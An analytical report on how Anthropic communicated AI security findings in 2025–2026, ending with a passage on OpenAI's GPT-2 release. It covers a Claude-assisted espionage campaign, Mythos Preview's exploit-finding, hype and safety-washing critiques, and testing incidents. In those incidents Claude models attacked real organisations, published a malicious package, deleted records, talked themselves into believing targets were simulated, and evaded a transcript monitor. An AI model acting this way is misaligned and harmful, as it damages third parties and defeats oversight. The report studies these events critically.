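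Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. He attributed the campaign to China because of overlaps with known groups, the choice of targets, and details such as the attackers keeping office hours and apparently pausing for a Chinese holiday. He said he had more evidence that he could not reveal. Private sharing helps defenders, but it leaves everyone else relying on Anthropic's word. Outside confirmation can also be slow. SC Media, a security news outlet, pointed out that victims may need to finish their own investigations before they speak, and that governments coordinate carefully before they accuse anyone.

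In its public summary, Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The next day it changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate hundreds of times lower, which matches the full report. The company files the summary under "Policy" on its website, although that label does not show who wrote it. If the number grew between the investigators and the public, that is the kind of mistake to expect from a company that wants to impress people. But this was the only plain error, and Anthropic corrected it quickly and openly.

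The central claim is plausible. Researchers at New York University had already used a similar framework and a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, and none of these critics showed that the campaign had not happened. However, Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to notice them, and suspected they wanted the publicity. The 80 to 90% figure and the claim that the campaign was a historical first rest on logs that the public cannot see.

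Critics thus suspected a team outside the policy division of hype. They were judging the company, and few would have cared who the team reported to.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The Frontier Red Team published its evidence on Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, a month after Anthropic announced that the team would join the Anthropic Institute. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and write working attacks on them. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an attack overnight and found a finished one in the morning.

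The team put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it read the code and experiment. Separate copies of the model worked on different files, beginning with those most likely to contain flaws. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had contained one flaw for 27 years. Computers number the data they exchange, and OpenBSD did not check the first number in one kind of acknowledgment. An attacker could send a number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed. OpenBSD then treated the number as both too low and too high, wrote to an address that did not exist, and crashed. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but the team admitted that this price is misleading because they had made a thousand runs for just under $20,000 and could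 not have known which would succeed.

Carlini and colleagues' largest claim, that there were thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, was the hardest to check. Developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, and naming the others would have helped attackers. Contractors working for Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. The team wrote that if the rest were similar, it had over a thousand more critical flaws. A random sample of 198 would give the 89% a margin of error of about four percentage points, but the sample was probably not random, because the team's practice was to send the contractors the most severe flaws. The model's ratings might be less accurate for the others.

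To offset the secrecy, the team published hashes of some of its unreleased findings. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from it, but once the company releases the file, anyone can confirm that the two match. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's developers. Because the hashes are already public, the company cannot make up a finding afterwards, and outsiders will notice if a hashed finding never appears. They cannot, however, use the hashes to learn about results the team left out.

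### What outsiders found

The British government's AI Security Institute had its own access to the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. The institute then tested Mythos on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first scouting to full takeover, that would take people an estimated 20 hours. The table compares Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model.

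| Test | Who ran it | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working attacks built from flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | Anthropic | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Fully patched open-source programs hijacked | Anthropic | 0 | 10 |
| Full takeovers in The Last Ones | AI Security Institute | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | AI Security Institute | 16 | 22 |

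Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If the two models were equally able and three of their twenty attempts succeeded, all three successes would go to Mythos by chance about one time in ten. Later tests removed most of that doubt. In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It was also the first model to complete a second exercise, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

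The institute cautioned that it could not tell from its first results whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system, because its test networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* highlighted the institute's finding that Mythos did about as well as other leading models on shorter, isolated tasks. Its advantage was in long attacks that required it to link many steps.

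In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that systematic evaluations showed cyber abilities doubling in six months. The government institute's estimate that month was eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over a year, doubling times of six, eight and 4.7 months multiply ability by about 4, 2.8 and 5.9, respectively. The two organizations may not have measured the same thing, but Anthropic's figure looked somewhat alarmist in November and too mild three months later. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the institute's faster trend.

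The maintainers of a program are good judges of whether a flaw in it is real. OpenBSD's developers patched the 27-year-old flaw, and the developers of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, fixed three of the model's findings in a single release. Anthropic had earlier reported 112 flaws found by Opus 4.6 to the makers of Firefox, and according to the company all of them were genuine. This record is better than the company's in 2024, when its security chief said an earlier Claude model could find complex flaws with "trivial prompting". The Stack reported that the researcher Sean Heelan noticed the model had apparently made up both the flaw in the company's example and the repair.

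A patched flaw is not necessarily severe. Carlini and colleagues conceded that a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg would be hard to turn into an attack. Mythos also failed to build a working attack from a flaw it found in software that cloud providers use to keep customers' programs separate.

A smaller, cheaper model might have found some of the same flaws, but a fair comparison would give it the same job. Recognizing the OpenBSD flaw in a few lines that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system, and building a working attack is a further step. Among other leading developers' models, GPT-5.5 was close behind Mythos by May, and in October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Anthropic was then lobbying for limits on Chinese access to chips, which gave it an interest in making that claim.

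On this evidence, Mythos was much better than its predecessor at building attacks and carrying out long ones, and the flaws that developers patched were real. In April, the figure of thousands of severe flaws was still an extrapolation, and nobody had demonstrated that Mythos could defeat a well-defended organization. Outsiders still depended on the company for some of the most striking results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that headline figures for the next version came partly from internal setups that nobody else could use. It also said that this was common in the industry and that Anthropic explained its model comparisons more fully than OpenAI or Google.

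### Why critics suspect the warnings

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the widely read blogger Scott Alexander sorts the suspicions into three theories: that warnings of danger are advertising, that companies want regulations that shut out competitors, and that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. He rejects all three as "clearly false". The theories rest on different evidence, so each needs to be tested separately.

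According to the advertising theory, alarming findings help sell models, because a model that can break into a browser seems able to handle a customer's code, and a model too dangerous to sell gets more press than one on sale. Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reported one expert's view that Anthropic's warnings were "pure hype" from a company presenting itself as the only one people could trust. The espionage report lends this some support. Near the end, Anthropic asks why it should keep building models that hackers can misuse, answers that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defense, and advises security teams to experiment with AI.

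But advertising is supposed to increase sales, and Anthropic limited sales of Mythos. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building attacks as one of the main reasons for releasing it only to selected partners. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public in June, and its head of product management told Fortune (2026) that the company was now more confident in its guardrails. The US government also imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards. Limiting access for two months gave paying customers time to go to a competitor, although a skeptic can answer that scarcity is good publicity for a launch.

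The regulatory theory came from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. After the espionage report, he accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open models "regulated out of existence". He also told a senator who was alarmed by the report that people seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to a company's own advantage, were manipulating him. Meta had an interest in the matter too, because it had released many of its models for anyone to download.

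The espionage report recommends sharing information about threats, better detection and stronger safety controls, but not restrictions on open models. A month later, however, Graham discussed the same campaign in a statement to Congress in which he also asked for chip controls against Chinese competitors. Anthropic's leaked draft bill doesn't fit LeCun's version of capture well, since its critics thought it too lenient. It better fits another version, in which a large company benefits from mild federal rules that override stricter state ones. So there is evidence that Anthropic seeks rules it can accept, but little evidence that it invented a danger to get them.

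Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, is a serious advocate of the distraction theory. She says that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from existing models, including ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes and, according to security researchers, to steal Mexican government data.

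This criticism does not fit the two announcements very well, because the espionage report described a crime that had already taken place and Mythos found flaws in software already in use. The criticism is more persuasive when applied to the choice of tests. The Frontier Red Team is assigned to look for catastrophic abilities, so it could do honest work for years without learning how often Claude gives patients bad advice.

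### What sincerity can settle

Alexander's first argument against the plot theories is that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also points to people who left AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

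The survey is the stronger evidence. A list of people who quit in alarm cannot show how common their opinion is, because it leaves out people who quit for other reasons, such as a better salary. Alexander also counts Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, among the unaffiliated, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak freely. Still, marketing is an unlikely explanation for the alarm when so many academics and former employees share it without being paid to.

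His second argument is that Amodei voiced the worry before he had a product to sell. Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about the risk from superintelligent AI in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that companies might neglect safety in a race to be first. This timing nearly rules out the possibility that Amodei himself invented the worry to sell a product.

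Alexander's last argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The argument has force, because most industries deny that their products are dangerous to avoid attracting lawsuits and regulators. But warnings that would ruin an airline may not harm an AI company. Clark himself called Anthropic's safety spending a profit center, and investors do not seem to have minded the warnings. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

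These arguments are about whether people at AI companies believe what they say. They rule out a conspiracy in which executives privately think the danger is nonsense, but they do not show that a particular result is accurate or fairly presented. A survey about extinction, for example, is not evidence of whether Claude did 80% or 50% of the work in the spying campaign. Sincere evaluators also have a reason to lead with the frightening number, because they think people are in danger and want them to act. They may run one more test when a result looks too mild and accept an alarming one the first time, without writing anything they believe is false.

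### The opposite charge

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". They also say it uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week.

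The signatories agree on little else. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fears that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. A few have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models.

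In *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reports that the center accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The change to the pause commitment is public record, and the leaked draft gives the lobbying charge some support. The center did not accuse Anthropic's testers of faking a result.

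The center also does not think the company's warnings are false. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that Amodei and three other Anthropic founders had signed the center's earlier statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The center complains that Anthropic does not act as if it believed the warnings. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, who posts online as So8res (2026), adds that the company plays down the danger when pressed. When the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation. Soares says the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

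Khlaaf also accuses Anthropic of safety-washing, but for different reasons. When the company revised its scaling policy, she said it was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests, to show that it was "open for business". The center thinks Anthropic takes future catastrophes too lightly, while Khlaaf thinks it has always dwelt on them too much, so Anthropic could satisfy one of them and still be accused of safety-washing by the other.

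### Amodei's list of sacrifices

Amodei had answered similar criticism four weeks before the statement. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, and Amodei replied on October 21 with nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents both lists. Calvin's includes $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, the end of the pause commitments and the leaked bill. Amodei's includes support for California's disclosure law, strict filters on biology questions, the delay of Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund.

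Amodei called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have better handled both the draft bill and a letter to Congress that it later walked back.

A sacrifice is evidence of good faith only if a company that merely wanted to look safe would have refused to make it. By that standard, some of Amodei's examples are much stronger than others. Publishing long safety reports costs little and earns trust. Export controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors more than they hurt Anthropic. The biology filters are better evidence, because they annoy paying scientists and, he said, rivals use them as a sales argument. The delay of Mythos is probably better still. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had models of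 that class in February but did not release them generally until June, and that Amodei estimated it had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mowshowitz accepted that the sacrifices were real and costly, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic's hand in several cases.

Amodei calls the strategy he was defending a "race to the top," in which Anthropic shows that a company can build AI responsibly and others have to follow. He says this works much better if Anthropic is among the leaders. The difficulty is that almost anything that helps Anthropic grow then also counts as helping safety, including a frightening report that attracts customers. Someone inside the company could sincerely believe this and never notice a conflict between growth and safety, but an outsider has no such reason to treat them as the same aim.

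Comparison with other companies partly supports Amodei. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, Anthropic ranked first of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index and led in five of six areas, but its grade was C+. A company can truthfully advertise itself as the safest in its industry and still lead customers to overestimate its safety.

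### When both charges are true

The hype critique is about the model and the charge of safety-washing is about the company, so both can be true of a developer that exaggerates its model's abilities and its own caution. The charges contradict each other only when they concern the same claim. If Soares is right that Amodei understates the chance of human extinction, anyone who says he overstates it is wrong. But Anthropic could understate that chance and still have exaggerated how little of the work the Chinese hackers did themselves.

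Some dangers are also more convenient for a company to report than others. Skill at hacking makes a model look powerful, and defenders will pay for it. If the danger is foreign spies, the company can blame outsiders. It has no such advantages when it reports that its own staff lost control of a model or that its research plans were reckless. A self-interested company would therefore probably publicize its models' abilities and the threat from attackers more than its own failures.

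Anthropic fits this pattern only loosely. It chose the most dramatic description of the spying campaign, and its chief executive avoided Cooper's question. But it also described Claude's made-up results in the same report, and Amodei has warned for years about AI that escapes human control, including his own company's. Where the pattern holds, a reader can adjust for it by asking for more evidence when a company praises its own conduct than when it admits a fault. This works no matter who supervises the testers, but it is harder when the executives who supervise them also decide which danger the public hears about first.

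## How Anthropic explained its 2026 testing incidents to Congress

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during hacking tests that should have had no internet connection. Over the next six weeks, the company explained the incidents to the public, then to Congress, then to the public again, and by the end it had withdrawn part of its explanation. All the accounts covered the same incidents, so the differences between them must come from new analysis or from framing.

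### The incident report of July 30

Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company then began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day. It stopped its hacking tests, began contacting the affected organizations on July 27 and published the report on July 30.

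In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, the security firm that also tested Astra for OpenAI, had built the tests. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application. Anthropic had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

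Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic based this judgment on what the models wrote as they worked. The models mostly described the systems they found as part of a simulation, so the company concluded that they believed they were in one.

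The report also contained a good deal of evidence against that judgment. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that it was not on the real internet. Anthropic conceded that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went "fall short of ideal behavior" and that there was no perfectly sharp line between operational and alignment failures.

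The operational label appears near the end of the report, in a list of differences between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's. Every item favors Anthropic. According to the report, Anthropic found the incidents itself, its models used an open connection instead of breaking out, the failure was mainly operational, and its newest model stopped on its own after realizing that its target was real. Either an engineer or someone worried about how Anthropic would compare with its competitor could have written the list. The report names no individual authors, only Anthropic.

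Some outsiders were also reluctant to describe the incidents as models running loose. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, the Washington Post's editorial team objected to calling them "escapes". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, called Anthropic's operational framing important but advised clients not to draw too narrow a lesson from it. A business that uses AI agents needs to know whether they can do real damage, whatever the cause.

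### The lawmakers' questions and the reply

Twenty-two House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to Amodei on August 10. They asked 17 questions, requested the incident logs, and called for hearings and an investigation into Anthropic's "culpability" (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Twenty-nine lawmakers sent a separate letter to OpenAI, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and had his own policy goal, which Transformer reported was a ban on superintelligence.

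Question 16 addressed the weakest part of the July report. The lawmakers observed that the operational label seemed to depend on the models' written reasoning, and they cited Anthropic's own finding that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behavior. They asked whether the company had checked the models' stated beliefs in any other way, such as by examining the models' internal activity or rerunning them with altered evidence, and if not, why the transcripts were enough.

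Anthropic had become less confident about its models by the time it replied to Congress. In mid-August, an item on the investor site Webull reported that the company's new risk report had raised the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and that the company acknowledged having seen models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic attributed the higher rating to the incidents in its hacking tests, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The change therefore reflected doubt more than a new finding. Still, Anthropic treated the incidents as relevant to alignment in its risk report shortly before it played down that connection in its reply to Congress.

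Anthropic's reply to Casar is dated August 24, the deadline the lawmakers had set. In its key sentence, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best seen as "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin later quoted that sentence in the list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduced.

In July, Anthropic had written that the incidents were closer to one kind of failure than the other, but in the letter it chose one and dismissed the other. It did disclose the awkward facts, however. Casar's quotations from the letter show that Anthropic told him Mythos 5 had recognized what publishing the package would mean on the real internet, and had "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Anthropic also told him it was running follow-up experiments, but gave him few results.

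The sentence can be defended as literally true. Even in September, after much more analysis, Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued any goal beyond the assigned task, and it still believed that a properly sealed environment would have prevented the incidents. But a model with no goal of its own can still be misaligned if it does harm to complete its assigned task. Anthropic had ruled out the most sinister kind of misalignment, and a member of Congress could easily have concluded that it had ruled out every kind.

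### What Casar wanted answered

Casar (2026) replied on September 2 that the response was "insufficient". He objected most to its silence about Anthropic's internal use of its models. He had asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized environment, whether the company had disclosed those events to anyone, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. He also listed questions that Anthropic had left wholly or partly unanswered:

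- What dates, models and kinds of test did the 141,006 runs cover, and were the three incidents the only ones?
- Had anyone inside or outside the company warned that such an incident might happen?
- What instructions did the models receive, and what did their written reasoning show?
- How did a model try to get money during one of the incidents, and how close did it come?
- What rules determine when staff must report an incident to the company's leadership, the victims and the government?
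- What did Anthropic still not know about each incident?
- Would it commit to safeguards that guaranteed no recurrence, and would it keep pursuing AI that improves itself before it had them?
- Did anyone at Anthropic or Irregular notice unusual activity before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs?

He added new questions about what had happened to the internal research model, whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs until an outside review was complete, and when it would publish a full report, including its experimental results.

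Casar was also unimpressed by what Anthropic had told him. By its own account, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and the company started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its public models "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents", but he answered that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. He set a deadline of September 15.

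### The September assessment

Anthropic began to change its explanation two days before Casar's second letter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems. The models interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. These conclusions, which the company called preliminary, appeared only a week after the earlier letter.

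The full assessment followed on September 9 and began by correcting the number of incidents. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic discovered that its July search had missed a set of tests with internet access. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. A week before the assessment, Casar had asked whether the three known incidents were the only ones. Anthropic did not say which day in August it made the discovery, so it could have been before or after the August 24 letter.

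The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including all of the Frontier Red Team's. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. A Claude model may be a poor judge of other Claude models, but it did find every known case.

The assessment called the two alignment problems "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Anthropic also retracted the basis of its July judgment, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when the only evidence was Claude's own statements. By then it had tested those statements in other ways, which the lawmakers had asked about in question 16.

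Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run in isolation and asked whether it pointed to a real system. The copies answered yes 79% of the time. During the run, the model clearly recognized evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the evidence was real. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because the copies had not read the prompt that ruled out internet access, and trusting that prompt would reasonably have made the model harder to convince.

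In a stronger experiment, researchers added signs that the internet was real and reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked only because it thought the systems were simulated, it should have attacked less often once it doubted that. It gave up its original route to publishing the package only when researchers inserted a line explicitly stating that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of reruns.

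Momentum seems to have been part of the problem. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to attack only the named targets came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder.

The most reassuring detail in the July report also looked weaker. The internal research model had stopped its attack when it realized the target was real, which Anthropic had cited as a reason for "cautious optimism". But it kept attacking in most reruns, so Anthropic concluded that the model might have stopped by luck. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July report had not mentioned.

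Anthropic then checked whether its safeguards would have caught the incidents. The filters on its public models would have blocked all three of the original ones, as Anthropic had told Casar. But a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The same reasoning had misled Anthropic's staff in July. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

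Finally, the company recreated the situation in a simulation and tested eight models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12% for Sonnet 5. The exact rates deserve little weight because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior and other AI models graded the results. The gap between the models is stronger evidence, since they all faced the same kind of test. A misconfiguration can explain how Mythos 5 reached the internet, but not why it behaves so much worse than other Claude models in similar conditions.

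### Why the explanation changed

Anthropic says it made its July mistake because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which limited its analysis. That is believable, because only a week passed between the start of the search and the report, and the victims needed to know. But the company could have described the break-ins promptly and left their cause open until it had finished its experiments.

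Haste is a less convincing explanation for the letter. Anthropic sent it 25 days after the incident report and two weeks after the lawmakers had pointed out the weakness in the analysis. The decisive results may have arrived in the week between the letter and the August 31 post. But some of the evidence for recklessness was already in the July report, and Anthropic had described milder versions of both problems in earlier system cards. Even without new experiments, Anthropic could have told Congress that the question was still open.

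Lawyers may have been cautious about the letter because the lawmakers had raised both negligence and a full investigation. Such caution would help explain the missing logs and the unanswered questions. It doesn't explain the sentence about misconfiguration well, because a lawyer worried about negligence would hardly want the company to stress that it and its contractor had set up the test wrongly.

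Concern for reputation would explain that sentence better. Anthropic could repair a test environment in a few weeks, whereas a reckless model is a defect in the product it sells. The company presents itself as the most careful in the industry, and by late October it had filed to go public. But no public evidence shows that anyone chose the wording for these reasons, and the company later voluntarily published a much more damaging account.

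Bad publicity might have affected the assessment's timing or tone, but probably not its findings. Casar had rebuked Anthropic in public, and Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on September 8, the day before the assessment appeared. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* linked his criticism to the summer's incidents. A cynic could say that candor had become the better way to protect the company's reputation. But Anthropic had told Casar about its follow-up experiments in August, and no one could have produced the assessment in a day.

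Whoever answered Congress probably reused the July explanation while researchers were still revising it, and inadvertently dropped its qualifications. Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, later said publicly that the sentence was a mistake and did not represent the company's best understanding. His remark suggests that people at Anthropic had a better understanding than the letter reflected, but it does not show whether whoever wrote the letter had asked them.

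### The policy arm's part in it

Anthropic has not said who drafted or approved the letter. Casar addressed his objections to Amodei, and his office treated the reply as the chief executive's in its press release, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Answering a congressman would be normal work for Anthony Cimino's federal affairs team, but nothing public ties the team to this letter. Neither the July report nor the August 31 post names an individual author. The September assessment depends on experiments that only technical staff could have run, although others may have edited it.

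The operational explanation was in the company's incident report more than three weeks before the letter, so a policy team did not need to invent it. If policy staff drafted the reply, they may have only restated a mistaken technical judgment in firmer words. A policy arm can still distort a finding this way, because a congressman who reads "rather than" would not know that the matter is unsettled, as an engineer who reads "closer to" would.

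The episode also gives some support to Jack Clark's original reason for putting testers in the policy division, which was to keep their evidence close to the people who talk to governments. By August 2026 the Frontier Red Team and the lobbyists had separate chiefs, and Congress received an older explanation a week before the public received a newer one. Closer contact between researchers and policy staff might have prevented this, but it might equally have given policy staff more say in the September assessment. The separation cannot fully explain what happened, because whoever wrote the letter knew about the follow-up experiments.

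### How Anthropic took the sentence back

Anthropic gradually backed away from the letter's wording. Its August 31 post contradicted the impression the letter had given but did not openly correct it. On September 9, Anthropic admitted that it had made too much of Claude's stated beliefs, but it was referring to the July report. In October, Calvin wrote that Anthropic had "later walked back" the letter, and on October 21 Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. Amodei took responsibility, but in Mowshowitz's reading of his reply, he also seemed to think that a company making many decisions should expect some errors of this kind.

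The direction of the errors matters to an outsider judging Anthropic's statements. The July report and the August letter both erred by being too reassuring about the models, while lawmakers were calling for an investigation. Two documents are too few to establish a habit, but they do not fit the claim that Anthropic always exaggerates danger.

### A technical report with a policy position

By September, Anthropic was drawing a political conclusion from the incidents. It wrote in the assessment that it supported "pacing frontier AI development", which means slowing the most advanced work so that safety research can keep up, partly because a model's behavior is hard to predict. The August 31 post went further, calling for the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to slow down together "as soon as possible". Some of the company's leaders and many of its employees had recently signed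 a letter calling for more coordination.

The argument is reasonable, because if developers cannot tell before release how a model will behave, more time to learn would help. But the experiments tested how a few Claude models behaved, so they cannot show whether competitors would keep an agreement to slow down or how anyone would verify it. Graham's request for chip controls had the same weakness.

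The explanation also supported the policy. Anthropic could fix an operational failure itself with better checks on its contractors, but an alignment failure that nobody yet knows how to prevent is a problem for every developer, and so a reason to ask all of them to slow down. The alignment explanation, though more damaging, was therefore not entirely against Anthropic's interests. This is not a reason to doubt the September findings, since the experiments support them and the company admitted that its own pre-release tests had missed the problem.

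### METR's investigation

Anthropic announced in July that it was discussing an independent review with METR. They had reached an agreement by September 9, when Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised "wide-ranging access". METR could examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, whom Anthropic would allow to share confidential information. METR would also investigate the January incident, which Anthropic had not yet studied in the same depth.

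The initial agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides consented. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but it could have refused an extension. Casar had asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's findings in full. Access to employees matters as much as access to transcripts, because an outsider judging the August 24 letter would most want to know when the researchers concluded that misalignment was part of the problem and whom they told.

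## OpenAI, where capability testing sits with the technical staff

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. It released a small version and held back the full one, warning that people could use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Jack Clark, who later took charge of Anthropic's testers, was OpenAI's policy director and helped defend the decision in the press. He told the Guardian that many people outside OpenAI would be better than its own staff at working out how to misuse the model. Some researchers accused the company of hype.

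Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions in stages while it looked for misuse. When it published the full model on November 5, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had not seen anyone act on the idea. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train the model to write propaganda, but not that any had done so. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest version's 6.72, so the last stage of the release added little to the danger.

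The lack of misuse could mean that the warning was exaggerated, that the delay worked, or that OpenAI could not see what people were doing. The first explanation has some support, because two computer science graduates from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model in August, and no visible flood of propaganda followed. OpenAI reported in 2024, though, that propagandists had used later models. Nobody had set a threshold for GPT-2 in advance, so the 2019 decision depended on a forecast of how people would behave. Policy staff could reasonably help make that forecast, but outsiders had no measurement to check it against.

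### How testing moved away from policy

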